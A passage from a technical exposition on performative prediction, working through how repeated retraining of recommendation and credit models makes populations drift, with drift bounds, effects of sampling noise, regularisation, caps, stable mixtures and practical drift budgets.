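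People who ignore the site's recommendations drift too. Suppose only half of the visitors respond directly to the model, but everyone still follows the mean with weight 0.8. The population's sensitivity falls to 0.25 and the mean settles at 1.33 hours. The visitors who respond watch for 1.4 hours, and the others watch for 1.27 hours, up from 1, because they follow the mean. Comparing the two groups would give an estimated effect of 0.13 hours, although the average visitor's watch time has risen by 0.33 hours.

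Social influence can also dampen a population's response. For example, drivers avoid roads that other drivers use, which corresponds to a negative weight. With w = −0.8, and the constant raised from 0.2 to 1.8 to keep the baseline at 1, the population's sensitivity is 0.1/1.8 = 0.056, about half the individual response.

The effects of social influence and multiple systems also compound. Suppose ten sites each have an individual response of 0.01, and visitors follow the mean with weight 0.8. A site that tested its model on isolated visitors, with the other sites' models frozen, would predict a drift of 0.01 hours. Together the sites have a direct effect of 0.1, which social influence raises to 0.5, and the mean drifts by one hour. The site's prediction is too low by a factor of about 100, although it measured its own effect correctly.

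### When part of the population does not respond

A part of the population that ignores the model makes drift smaller, as long as that part stays still. *Partially Performative Prediction* describes this with a mixture. In round t the population is

(1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜQₜ,

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, Qₜ is an outside distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is the outside share. The outside part could consist of people who don't notice the recommendations, or it could represent seasons, policy changes and market forces.

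If a fixed share α of the population does not respond to the predictions, the contraction factor shrinks from κ to (1 − α)κ. This is why the drift at ε = 0.9 fell from 9 hours to 0.82 hours when half the visitors ignored the recommendations.

When the outside part moves, the stable point moves too. Suppose the outside half starts watching 2 hours on average, perhaps because a rival service has closed. Without a model, the population mean would rise by 0.5 hours, from 1 to 1.5. With the model, the stable mean rises by 0.91 hours, from 1.82 to 2.73, so retraining nearly doubles the effect of an event unrelated to the model.

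The paper bounds this movement. If (1 − αₜ)κ is below 1, the distance between the stable models of rounds t and t + 1 is at most

β/(γ − (1 − αₜ)εβ) × (αₜ W1(Qₜ, Qₜ₊₁) + |αₜ − αₜ₊₁|C),

where C is an upper limit on the distance between the outside distribution and the responding part of the population at the new stable point. The first term in the brackets is the movement of the outside part, weighted by its share. The second covers changes in the share itself. The factor in front measures how much retraining amplifies both.

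The example reaches this limit exactly. The outside part moves by 1 hour and has a share of one half, and the factor in front is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, so the bound is 0.91 hours. A change in the share can matter as much as a change in behaviour. If the outside part keeps watching for 1 hour but shrinks from 50% to 40% of visitors, the stable mean rises from 1.82 to 2.17 hours, even though no individual's rule for responding has changed.

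The bound limits each change separately and does not make later changes smaller. Path length can therefore grow without limit even if κ is tiny. Suppose the outside mean switches between 1 and 2 hours every few months, and the site retrains often enough for the population to settle between switches. The population mean then moves by 0.91 hours at every switch, so a hundred switches add 91 hours to path length, although the mean stays between 1.82 and 2.73 hours. Setting ε to zero would reduce each move to 0.5 hours, but path length would still grow without limit. If the outside mean instead rises by 0.1 hours every year, net displacement also grows without limit.

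Fast outside changes have a smaller effect than slow ones. If the outside mean switches every round, the site always predicts from the previous round's viewing, which was high when the new outside mean is low. The population mean then alternates between 2.10 and 2.44 hours, a change of 0.34 hours each round, compared with 0.5 without a model. This kind of retraining therefore dampens rapid swings but amplifies slow trends, so someone who tested the model over a few volatile weeks could conclude that it steadies the population, even though it amplifies changes over several years.

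Path length can be infinite even when the outside share αₜ shrinks over time. If αₜ falls in proportion to 1/t while the outside distribution keeps jumping by the same amount, the moves add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. If αₜ falls in proportion to 1/t² instead, the total is finite.

*Partially Performative Prediction* also proves guarantees for retraining in a changing world, but these concern accuracy. They bound the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the deployed model's loss and the loss of that round's stable model. For repeated retraining, this sum is at most a constant times the initial distance from the stable point plus the path length of the stable points. The guarantee takes the path length as given and does not limit it. A site could follow the moving stable point closely and keep the sum small while the population travels any distance.

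In the paper's experiment, the effect of the outside share depended on whether the outside group itself changed. The experiment used credit-card records for 30,000 people and modelled applicants as adjusting some of their features to suit the classifier. When the outside group's average features changed at random in every round, performance relative to the stable point was best if the outside share shrank quickly. When the outside group stayed fixed, the order reversed, and performance was best with a population made up entirely of the outside group. Both groups are modelled, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of real applicants ignores a lender's model.

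Outside change also makes it harder to tell how much the model caused. In the example, the model adds 0.82 hours while the outside half watches for 1 hour. After the outside half moves to 2 hours, the mean is 2.73 with the model and would be 1.5 without it, so the model now adds 1.23 hours. To find the model's effect by subtracting the outside change of 0.5 hours from the total, one must also know what viewing would have been without the model in each period.

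### Retraining on a sample

Repeated retraining, as defined so far, uses the whole population, but a real site has only a sample. Theorem 3.10 in Perdomo and colleagues' paper covers the case where the site draws a fresh sample after each deployment and fits the next model to it. The guarantee is weaker in several ways than the one for whole populations.

Under the theorem, with high probability the models come within a chosen radius δ of the stable point and stay there, instead of converging to the point itself. The theorem requires weaker feedback, with ε below γ/(2β), so κ must be below ½ instead of 1. It also requires the population to have thin tails, so that extreme data points are very rare.

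The required sample size in round t is of the order

(1/(εδ))ᵐ × log(t/p),

where m is the number of dimensions of a data point and p is the permitted probability of failure. This is exponential in m. If ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.25, then εδ = 0.1 and each additional dimension multiplies the sample by 10. Three dimensions require about 1,000 records, up to constants and the logarithm. The credit records in the paper's own simulation have ten features and one outcome, which requires about 100 billion. The simulation has 18,357. Halving δ would multiply the requirement by another 2,048.

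The reason is how the proof handles sampling error. The proof requires a sample large enough that its W1 distance from the true population is at most εδ. While the current model is more than δ from the stable one, this error is smaller than ε times the distance between the two models. The population itself can differ from the stable population by at most ε times that distance, so the two together are at most twice as large as in the original proof, and a round multiplies the model's distance from the stable one by at most 2κ. At κ = 0.4, guaranteeing a 90% cut in that distance takes 11 rounds instead of 3. Once the model is within δ, the error can be as large as the remaining distance, so the model may stop getting closer, but it can't move more than δ away again.

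The requirement that κ be below ½ comes from allowing such a large error. If the sample is always within a distance e of the population, the same argument shows that the next model's distance from the stable one is at most κ times the current distance plus (β/γ)e. For any κ below 1, the models then settle within

(β/γ)e/(1 − κ)

of the stable point. At κ = 0.9, with β/γ = 1 and a sampling error of 0.1 hours, that is within 1 hour.

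The exponential sample size is also a worst case. W1 compares entire distributions, and a sample needs very many points to resemble a population in eleven dimensions. Many models depend on much less than the full distribution. The watch-time site uses only the mean, so if watch times have a standard deviation of 1 hour, the mean of a sample of 100 visitors has a typical error of 0.1 hours, no matter how many other features the site records.

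*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids the exponential requirement by giving a different guarantee. If each round adds one record and the model is retrained on all past records, the expected loss of the mixture after T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most (ln T + 1)/T times a constant that depends on the slope and curvature of the loss. The fraction is about 0.001 after 10,000 rounds. This guarantee limits the mixture's loss but does not stop the population from moving, since the population that switches between 0 and 1 satisfies it.

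### How noise adds to drift

Sampling error has a bounded effect on net displacement. Suppose one site retrains on samples and an identical one sees the whole population. An error of e in one round changes the next population by at most κe, and each later round multiplies that difference by at most κ. The two populations therefore never differ by more than κe/(1 − κ), and adding this to s0/(1 − κ) gives a bound on net displacement with noise. With e = 0.1 hours, noise adds up to 0.1 hours at κ = 0.5 and up to 9.9 hours at κ = 0.99.

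Noise affects path length differently, because every round has a new error. Suppose the watch-time site with ε = 0.5 surveys 100 visitors each round, and individual viewing times have the same standard deviation of 1 hour. Without noise, the mean would approach 2 hours and total path length would be 1 hour. With noise, each sample mean is too high or too low by about 0.1 hours, so the next prediction is off by that amount and the true mean moves by half of it.

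Once the process has settled, mean watch time stays within about 0.11 hours of 2 in 95% of rounds. But if the errors are normally distributed, it still moves by an average of 0.046 hours per round. These moves add up to the length of the original drift after 22 rounds, and to 46 hours after 1,000. Surveying 10,000 visitors cuts the average move to 17 seconds, but the total still grows without limit. The bound on path length, s0/(1 − κ), therefore holds only for a site that trains on exact population data.

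With full persistence, noise can also make net displacement grow. Suppose the ranking has no systematic effect on viewing, but chance errors in each round's sample lead the site to promote videos slightly too much or too little. Each round, this raises or lowers mean watch time by 0.1 hours with equal probability, and visitors keep the new habit. The mean then follows a random walk in which upward and downward moves partly cancel, so the typical displacement after k rounds is 0.1√k hours, while the path length is 0.1k hours.

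| Persistence a | Typical displacement after 100 rounds (hours) | Typical displacement after 10,000 rounds (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |

As with a steady push, even slight fading of habits makes displacement level off. If habits never fade, chance alone could produce an hour of displacement after 100 rounds, and so could a model that pushed viewing up by 0.01 hours every round. The final population looks the same in both cases.

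## Choosing a retraining rule that limits drift

Engineers can choose how to update a model but not how visitors respond to it. Most published alternatives to full retraining change how fast the model reaches a stable point but not where that point is, so the population ends up in the same place, only later. To change where the population ends up, the site has to deploy a model that does not quite fit its own population.

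### Smaller steps and fewer deployments

Repeated gradient descent takes one step downhill on the loss instead of finding its minimum:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η × (the average of ∇ℓ(z; θₖ) over z drawn from D(θₖ)),

where η is the step size. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it as a cheap approximation to full retraining. In the watch-time example, it adds η times the latest error to the prediction. With ε = 0.9, η = 0.1 and a start from θ = 0, the first deployed prediction is 0.1 hours, which raises the mean by 0.09 hours instead of 0.9. Each round then closes 1% of the remaining distance, where full retraining closes 10%. The mean still rises by 9 hours in the end. A gradient step leaves a model unchanged only where the average slope is zero, and with a strongly convex loss that happens only at the best model for the current population. So both rules have the same stable points.

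The convergence condition is also the same. *Partially Performative Prediction* covers repeated gradient descent for any κ below 1, with the step size

η = (γ − εβ)/(2(β_θ² + ε²β²)),

where β_θ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters. For the watch-time site at ε = 0.9 this gives a step of 0.028, and half the drift takes about 250 rounds.

Smaller steps do help when higher predictions reduce viewing. Suppose the mean is 1 − 0.5θ and training starts from θ = 0. Full retraining overshoots, so the mean travels 1 hour in total to end a third of an hour below the baseline. With η = 0.5, the mean falls steadily to the same level and travels only that third of an hour. Smaller steps also allow more problems to converge. If the mean is 1 − 2θ, full retraining diverges, but any positive step size below ⅔ converges. However, if the mean is 1 + εθ with ε at or above 1, no positive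 step size converges.

When there are several stable points, the step size can determine which one the site reaches. In the earlier example, the stable predictions are 1, 2.5 and 7 hours, and the baseline mean is 2.6. Full retraining starts at θ = 2.6 and climbs to 7. Gradient steps of 0.1 from θ = 0 give a first prediction of 0.26. Visitors ignore the video at that prediction, and the prediction settles at 1. The drift is then 1.6 hours down instead of 4.4 hours up.

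A site can also deploy less often. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues distinguish greedy deployment, which releases a new model after every gradient step on a single record, from lazy deployment, which takes many steps on fresh records between releases. *Partially Performative Prediction* analyses both for κ below 1, again assuming smoothness in the parameters and limited gradient noise. When nothing outside the model changes, its bound on the total excess loss over T rounds grows like √T for greedy deployment. For lazy deployment, the total stays bounded if the number of records per release grows faster than the square of the round number. Lazy deployment reduces the number of releases but not the drift. With ten exact gradient steps of 0.1 between releases, the watch-time site covers half of its 9 hours in 11 releases instead of 69.

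### Reusing past data

Full retraining uses only the latest population. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* studies affine risk minimisers, which fit each model to a weighted pool of past populations:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss over w₀D(θ₀) + w₁D(θ₁) + … + wₖD(θₖ),

where the weights add up to 1. The paper proves that these rules have the same stable points as full retraining. If the weights are non-negative and cover a fixed number of recent rounds, κ below 1 is still enough for convergence, because the pool is no further from the stable population than its most distant member.

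The paper also proves that averaging the last two populations can raise the convergence threshold from 1 to about 1.155. That result measures the population's response with the Pearson χ² divergence, which compares probability densities, rather than W1. Under W1, the paper gives only a limit on what past data can achieve. For any choice of weights, in some problems the distance to the stable point shrinks by a factor no better than κ/2 per round.

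Training on old data can speed up or slow down convergence, depending on the direction of the response. When the mean is 1 − 0.9θ, averaging the last two populations damps the overshoot, and the distance to the stable point is multiplied by about 0.67 each round instead of 0.9. When the mean is 1 + 0.9θ, old records slow the approach and the factor rises to 0.93. In the paper's simulation with credit records, widening the window from one population to two nearly halved the loss shift, the change in a fixed model's loss once people have responded to it. Widening it further brought smaller and smaller reductions.

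| Rule, with a mean of 1 + 0.9θ | Rise after 10 deployments (hours) | Deployments until half the drift has happened | Final rise (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 5.9 | 7 | 9 |
| One gradient step of 0.1 | 0.86 | 69 | 9 |
| Ten gradient steps of 0.1 per deployment | 4.4 | 11 | 9 |
| Full retraining on the last two populations | 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Full retraining on all records, including the baseline | 2.3 | about 530 | 9 |

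In the last row, a site that retrains weekly on all the data it has ever recorded needs about ten years to cover half the distance to the endpoint, and about 5 billion rounds to cover nine tenths. The site would be replaced long before its viewers reached 10 hours a week, so the endpoint matters little in this case. Slow rules therefore do limit drift over the life of a system, but relying on them requires an estimate of how long that life will be.

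### Penalising distance from the null model

Regularisation adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss. In the watch-time example the site would minimise

½(y − θ)² + (λ/2)θ²,

and the best model for a population with mean m is m/(1 + λ). Repeated retraining then follows θₖ₊₁ = (1 + εθₖ)/(1 + λ). It converges if ε is below 1 + λ, and the prediction settles at 1/(1 + λ − ε). At ε = 0.9 and λ = 1 that is 0.91 hours. The mean settles at 1.82 hours, so the drift is 0.82 hours instead of 9.

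| Penalty λ, with ε = 0.9 | Final prediction (hours) | Final mean (hours) | Drift (hours) | Mean minus prediction (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The drift bound accounts for this gain only if smoothness in the data has its own constant, β, as it does in *Partially Performative Prediction*. The slope of the penalty, λθ, doesn't involve the data, so the penalty adds λ to the curvature γ and nothing to β. This lowers κ from 0.9 to 0.9/2 = 0.45. The first shift also halves, to 0.45 hours, so the bound s0/(1 − κ) = 0.45/0.55 exactly matches the drift of 0.82 hours.

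Anagnostides and colleagues use one joint constant for both. The slope of the penalised loss changes by 2 for each unit of θ, so their β is 2 and the ratio is 0.9 × 2/2 = 0.9, the same as without the penalty. No penalty can bring a ratio defined this way below ε, because the slope of a γ-strongly convex loss always changes by at least γ per unit of θ. At ε = 2, retraining with λ = 3 halves the distance to its limit each round, and the mean settles at 2 hours. An engineer who relied on the joint constant would wrongly conclude that no penalty could make retraining converge at that ε.

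The penalty makes predictions less accurate. At λ = 1 the site predicts half of what people watch. It could double the figure when it forecasts server load or revenue, as long as it doesn't use the doubled figure in the ranking. A more serious problem may be that the penalty limits drift only where people respond to the size of a prediction. If the site only uses scores to sort videos, halving every score leaves the page unchanged, and visitors have no reason to behave differently.

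The penalty's target matters as much as its strength. A penalty of (λ/2)(θ − θₖ)² pulls towards the previous model, so it vanishes once the model stops changing. In the watch-time example it is equivalent to a gradient step of size 1/(1 + λ), and the mean still rises by 9 hours. A pull towards zero can't undo a shift that every deployment causes. On the site that launched with autoplay, where the mean is 4 + 0.5θ, setting λ = 1 cuts the drift from 7 hours to 4.33, and no value of λ brings it below 3.

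Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. For example, at the site with stable predictions of 1, 2.5 and 7 hours, setting λ = 1 leaves only a stable prediction of half an hour, with a mean of 1 hour. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one sees the 7-hour outcome as runaway consumption or as visitors having discovered a programme they loved.

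Choosing λ to minimise loss does not ensure that it limits drift. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) finds that, with unlimited data, the penalty that minimises loss is proportional to the strength of the performative effect. With limited data and little noise, the best penalty moves in the opposite direction to the effect on spurious features, which carry no real information about the outcome, so a stronger effect on those features can call for a weaker penalty.

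### Keeping the order of the videos

Hardt proves that a large enough regularisation penalty makes retraining converge to a multiple of the stable signal, however strong the feedback. The stable signal is the fixed part of his watch-time model, such as a video's quality. He argues that if clicks depend 90% on display rank and 10% on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality.

Hardt stresses that the order of the videos is preserved but the amount of viewing is not. In the 90–10 case without a penalty, predictions settle at exactly the quality score, so the ranking is right. The population still moves a long way, with clicks ending up at ten times what they would be if every prediction were zero.

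Even the ranking of videos is guaranteed to be correct only if feedback is equally strong for all of them. Suppose video A has a signal of 1.2 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while video B has a signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.9. Without a penalty, predictions settle at 2.4 hours for A and 10 hours for B, so B ranks first despite its weaker signal. By Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, a penalty above 1.9 restores the correct order.

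As an alternative to a penalty, Hardt proposes normalising the predictions. After each round, the site rescales the whole set to length 1 and deploys the result. If the stable signal has strength α and the feedback has strength β_f (zero or positive), the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal is multiplied each round by at most β_f/(α + β_f). The predictions therefore converge to the signal's direction for every β_f, unless they start exactly opposite to it. Normalising also limits drift, because predictions of length 1 can't move the outcomes by more than β_f. However, the predictions lose their units, so the site can use them to rank videos but not to forecast hours.

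### Caps and early stopping

Capping the parameters limits drift under any retraining rule, by the diameter bound. Stopping after k rounds limits drift to s0(1 − κᵏ)/(1 − κ). In the watch-time example, penalties, caps and early stopping are all ways of choosing the final prediction θ. The drift is εθ, and the mean exceeds the prediction by 1 − (1 − ε)θ.

At ε = 0.9, lowering θ by one hour removes 0.9 hours of drift and adds 0.1 hours of error, so avoiding an hour of drift adds about 7 minutes of error. At ε = 0.1, avoiding an hour of drift adds 9 hours of error. Lowering θ therefore adds the least error per hour of drift avoided when feedback is strongest, which is also when people most need to limit drift.

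The three methods differ when the engineers have underestimated ε. For settings that give similar drift at ε = 0.9, the table shows what happens if the true value is higher.

| Method | Drift at ε = 0.9 (hours) | Drift at ε = 1.5 (hours) | Drift at ε = 2 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ = 1 | 0.82 | 3 | no limit |
| Cap of 0.91 hours | 0.82 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Stop after the first deployment | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2 |

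A cap is the safer choice when nobody trusts the estimate of ε. With many videos, it is cruder than a penalty, because it gives every video above the cap the same score, while a penalty still scores them differently. Early stopping is less effective when people respond gradually. If only 1% of visitors adjust each week and a site freezes its first model after one round, the mean has risen by 32 seconds at that point, but it goes on to rise by 54 minutes under the frozen model.

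### Stability for any population

All of these rules still need some control over the population's response, the parameters or the number of rounds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* needs no condition on the response because its result is only a stable mixture, in which the site draws its model at random from a set and no fixed model would have done better on the resulting populations.

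There is a good reason to give up on single models. Anagnostides and colleagues prove their PPAD-hardness result by hiding other problems inside the population's response. Let T be any continuous map from models to models whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose the mean outcome is

(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), with λ a small positive number.

Under squared loss, the retrained model predicts this mean. A model is then stable exactly when T(θ) = θ, so any method for finding stable models also finds fixed points of T. If T has Lipschitz constant L, the sensitivity is at most 1 − λ + λL, so a small λ keeps κ close to 1. A small λ also shrinks the errors, so a solver has to be more precise the closer κ is to 1. In the sharpest version of the result, finding a model within a tolerance e of stability is hard even when κ is at most 1 + e/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001.

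The route to a stable mixture goes through online learning, in which a learner picks a model each round and then sees a loss function. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret heading to zero, even if an opponent chooses each loss function after seeing the model. The reduction has four steps:

1. In round t the site deploys θₜ and observes a record zₜ drawn from D(θₜ). The population acts as the opponent, and the loss function is ℓ(zₜ; θ).
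2. The no-regret guarantee says that, on the observed records, the deployed models lose on average at most Regret/T more than any fixed model.
3. Given the past, zₜ is a fair draw from D(θₜ). The gap between the loss on the record and the loss on the whole population therefore averages zero in every round, and the guarantee carries over to populations in expectation.
4. An average over rounds is the same as an average over a model drawn uniformly from θ₁, …, θ_T. That uniform mixture is therefore stable up to Regret/T.

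The proof doesn't use ε because no step compares D(θ) with D(θ′). Gradient descent with suitable step sizes qualifies when the loss is convex with slope at most G and the parameter set has finite width Δ. Its gap is then at most 1.5GΔ/√T.

The conclusion changes slightly if the population has memory, meaning that the population in round t depends on every earlier model. Steps 1 to 3 still hold, but step 4 fails because drawing θₜ again later would not reproduce the population of round t. The paper therefore proves that the sequence is stable, meaning that no fixed model would have done better on the populations that actually occurred. This comparison holds those populations fixed, although a different model would have produced different ones.

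*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs far fewer deployments. It deploys a model, measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting population, and uses that slope to rule out models that do no better on that population. It repeats this with the remaining models, then computes the mixture weights offline. With d parameters and a gap of e, it needs roughly d × ln(1/e) deployments. For 10 parameters and a gap of 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while the gradient-descent bound is on the order of a million. The loss must be convex; the paper gives a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least ¼.

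A retraining rule that uses few deployments can still move the population a lot. With one parameter, the method is essentially a bisection. Suppose the watch-time site with ε = 0.9 allows predictions from 0 to 30 hours. It first deploys the midpoint, 15, which moves the mean from 1 hour to 14.5. The next predictions are 7.5, 11.25 and 9.375. The path length comes to 27 hours, three times that of full retraining.

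Farina and Perdomo also prove that when κ is at most 1, the average of the models in their mixture is a stable model, up to the same gap. This is the first finite-sample guarantee at exactly κ = 1, but it does little to limit drift. In the watch-time example at ε = 1 with the same range, the only stable model is the cap, and the mean ends at 31 hours.

### A stable mixture whose population never settles

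A stable mixture of records doesn't guarantee that the population has stopped drifting. In the population whose outcomes are 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining on all the site's records makes the mixture stable, but everyone's outcome keeps flipping. The squared error per round approaches ¼, and the best fixed prediction in hindsight, ½, does no better.

If all baseline outcomes were 0 and the site had deployed a prediction of ½ and never retrained, every outcome would have stayed at 0. The population would not have drifted, and the error would have been ¼ in every round, the same as the stable mixture achieves. But this model is not stable, because a prediction of 0 fits those records perfectly, and an engineer who switched to that prediction would start the flipping.

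Getting closer to stability doesn't limit drift either. Farina and Perdomo describe a population in which every outcome is 1 when θ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Under their loss, an even mixture of the models a and −a has a stability gap of a. As a shrinks, the two models become almost identical and the mixture almost stable, but the outcomes in the two populations still differ by 2.

How much people move depends on how the site draws models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* points out that people respond to the prediction they personally receive, so the site could draw a separate model for each visitor. The table compares the options for an even mixture of ½ and a model just below it, starting from a baseline of zeros.

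| How the site draws | Net displacement | Average W1 movement per round | Visitors whose outcome changes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for everyone, every round | 0 or 1 | ½ | all or none |
| A new draw for each visitor, every round | ½ | 0 | half |
| One permanent draw for each visitor | ½ | 0 after the first round | none after the first round |

All three have the same average loss and are equally stable. A permanent draw is clearly best for limiting drift, although it means permanently treating two identical people differently.

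Stability does not guarantee a good model either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* cites work by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showing that a stable point can even maximise the loss after deployment. This can happen with κ below 1. For example, let θ lie between −½ and ½, and let half the outcomes be θ/2 + √(1 − θ²) and half θ/2 − √(1 − θ²). The sensitivity is at most 0.58, so retraining under the loss ½(y − θ)² converges to θ = 0. But the loss after deployment is ½ − ⅜θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining can't detect this because it doesn't account for how the spread of outcomes would change under another model.

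*The Stability of Online Algorithms* states that its results explain why common algorithms such as gradient descent "prevent runaway feedback loops". The paper specifies that in such a loop, developers keep replacing their model because it no longer fits the data. The claim is fair in that sense, because once a mixture is stable, no fixed model would have fitted the same data better.

The term "runaway" could mislead readers who take it to describe what happens to people. The guarantee for gradient descent assumes a parameter set of finite width, and when feedback is strong, the population stops drifting because of that width, not because of the algorithm. Suppose ε = 2 and the site allows predictions from 0 to 50 hours. Gradient descent pushes the prediction up to 50, and mean viewing reaches 101 hours a week. The site is then stable, because no allowed model fits those viewers better, but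 it has added 100 hours to everyone's weekly viewing.

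## Estimating the bound and monitoring drift in a deployed system

To choose a cap, a penalty or a stopping time, the site has to decide how much drift is acceptable and estimate how strongly the population responds. Ordinary deployment produces poor data for that estimate.

### Setting a drift budget

The drift budget, B, is the largest acceptable net displacement. The site fixes B before launch, trains its first model on the baseline, deploys it and measures the first shift, s0. The drift bound implies that the population stays within the budget if κ is at most 1 − s0/B.

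Suppose the watch-time site accepts at most 0.2 hours (12 minutes) of extra weekly viewing, and its first deployment adds 0.05 hours. Then κ can be at most 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75. If visitors instead keep every change and each round adds another 0.05 hours, the site reaches that limit in four rounds.

A site that plans to retire the system after k rounds can use the k-round bound, s0(1 − κᵏ)/(1 − κ), which allows a larger κ. With the same s0 and B, the increase in the allowed κ shrinks quickly as k grows.

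| Planned rounds | Largest κ that keeps drift within 0.2 hours |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| No fixed end | 0.75 |

The first shift alone can also rule out a plan. When κ is below 1, the final drift is always more than half of s0, so if the first shift is above 0.4 hours, this site will end up over budget whatever κ is. If habits carry over between rounds, ρ = a + bβ/γ replaces κ in all of these calculations.

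Someone also has to decide which changes count toward a displacement budget. Rodemann and colleagues discuss employment agencies that use risk predictions to decide who gets job training. These agencies want the training to move people into work, so a budget on total displacement would penalise them for succeeding. A separate budget for unintended changes, such as applicants editing their records, seems more sensible there.

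### Measuring the first shift

The easiest quantity in the budget rule to measure is s0, but sampling error can still exceed it. The W1 distance between two samples is almost always above zero, even when the population hasn't changed. If viewing times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, in which most visitors watch a little and a few watch a lot, two surveys of n visitors from the same population are about √(π/n) hours apart on average. With 1,000 visitors in each survey, that is 0.056 hours, which is more than the first shift in the budget example. With 100,000, it is 0.0056 hours.

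The site can estimate this noise by drawing two samples from its baseline records and computing the distance between them. With many features, the noise shrinks far more slowly as the sample grows, and the German job-seeker records that Rodemann and colleagues used have 28 features. It may then be better to track a few averages. The change in the average of any 1-Lipschitz quantity is a lower limit on W1, so if the true change in one such average exceeds B, the population has exceeded its budget. The population can also exceed its budget without changing any of the tracked averages.

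The estimate of s0 also depends on when it is measured. In the credit simulation of Brown and colleagues, three equally large groups start from identical records, and only the best-informed group responds to the first classifier immediately. Measuring s0 after one round would therefore capture a third of the full response. If instead a random 10% of people adjust in each round, the first measurement captures a tenth of the response, and the site would have to hold its first model fixed for 22 rounds to measure 90% of it.

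### Estimating sensitivity and the contraction factor

Perdomo and colleagues define ε over every pair of models in the parameter set, including models that nobody will ever deploy. For two models that the site has deployed, it can calculate the ratio

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) / ‖θ − θ′‖.

The largest such ratio is a lower limit on ε, but it can be far below ε. In the earlier example, a site's visitors ignore a video until the prediction passes 2 hours and then add 3 hours of viewing for each extra hour predicted. If the site has only deployed predictions below 2 hours, every ratio is 0, while the true ε is 3.

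Retraining makes this worse because its updates shrink as it converges, so later rounds provide less information about ε. In the watch-time example with ε = 0.5, the prediction changes by 3.5 seconds between rounds 10 and 11, and mean viewing changes by less than 2 seconds. If individual viewing times have a standard deviation of 1 hour, surveys of 10,000 visitors in each round measure the change in the mean with a typical error of 51 seconds.

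Deploying deliberately different models would give better data, but it would also shift the population. A model with ten weights can change in ten independent directions, so even if the population's response is exactly linear, the site needs at least eleven deployments to learn the full response.

The other two constants are less of a problem. Rodemann and colleagues point out that the designer can verify conditions on the loss but can only estimate the properties of the population's unknown response. Brown and colleagues go further, writing that there is "no clear way to verify in practice" that a fixed, deterministic transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements that retraining is sensible if the population's response is not too sensitive.

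A site can test part of the assumption by checking whether the population has memory. It deploys model A, then model B, then A again. If the two populations under A differ by more than the noise, either habits persist or something outside the system has changed. If they match, the result supports the assumption, but it comes from only one test with two models.

The site could also skip ε and estimate κ from the ratio of the second shift to the first. That ratio can't exceed κ, so it is again only a lower limit, and the estimate is noisy. Suppose the first two shifts are 0.5 and 0.45 hours, so the ratio is 0.9. With a fresh survey at each stage and the same standard deviation of 1 hour, the site needs about 8,700 visitors per survey to estimate the ratio with a standard error of 0.05. For the smaller shifts in the budget example, it needs about 740,000 per survey.

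Even that precision leaves a lot of uncertainty about drift. If κ is 0.90 ± 0.05, the multiplier 1/(1 − κ) is between 6.7 and 20, so a first shift of 0.05 hours (3 minutes) could lead to a limit between 20 minutes and an hour. A careful site would use the upper end of the interval in the budget rule, though here it would fail the test at either end.

### Decisions made at a cut-off

Many institutions act on whether a prediction passes a cut-off, not on its size. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. It cites 2025 work by Perdomo and colleagues, which found that graduation rates in Wisconsin public schools jump at this cut-off.

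The population's response can be continuous even when individuals' responses jump at a cut-off. Suppose the extra help raises a student's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points, and a model update raises every score by h. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share h of students crosses the cut-off. The graduation rate changes by 0.1h, so the sensitivity is 0.1.

But suppose 30% of students have the same score, perhaps because the model uses only a few broad categories. An update that moves this score across the cut-off changes the graduation rate by 3 points, however small the update is. The ratio of movement to update is 3 at h = 0.01 and 30 at h = 0.001, and it grows without limit as h shrinks, so no finite ε exists. In a real system, if the estimated ratio keeps rising as the models being compared get closer together, the response probably contains a jump.

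A school in this position has no κ for the budget rule, but it can use the size of the effect instead. If predictions affect students only through the extra help, and the help never changes any student's chance of graduating by more than 10 percentage points, then no retraining rule can move the graduation rate by more than 10 points from what it would be without help. The school can estimate the effect near the cut-off by comparing students just above and just below it, but students far from the cut-off may respond differently.

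### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

A lender sees every applicant's features but learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a badly wrong model, even when the population doesn't respond to the model.

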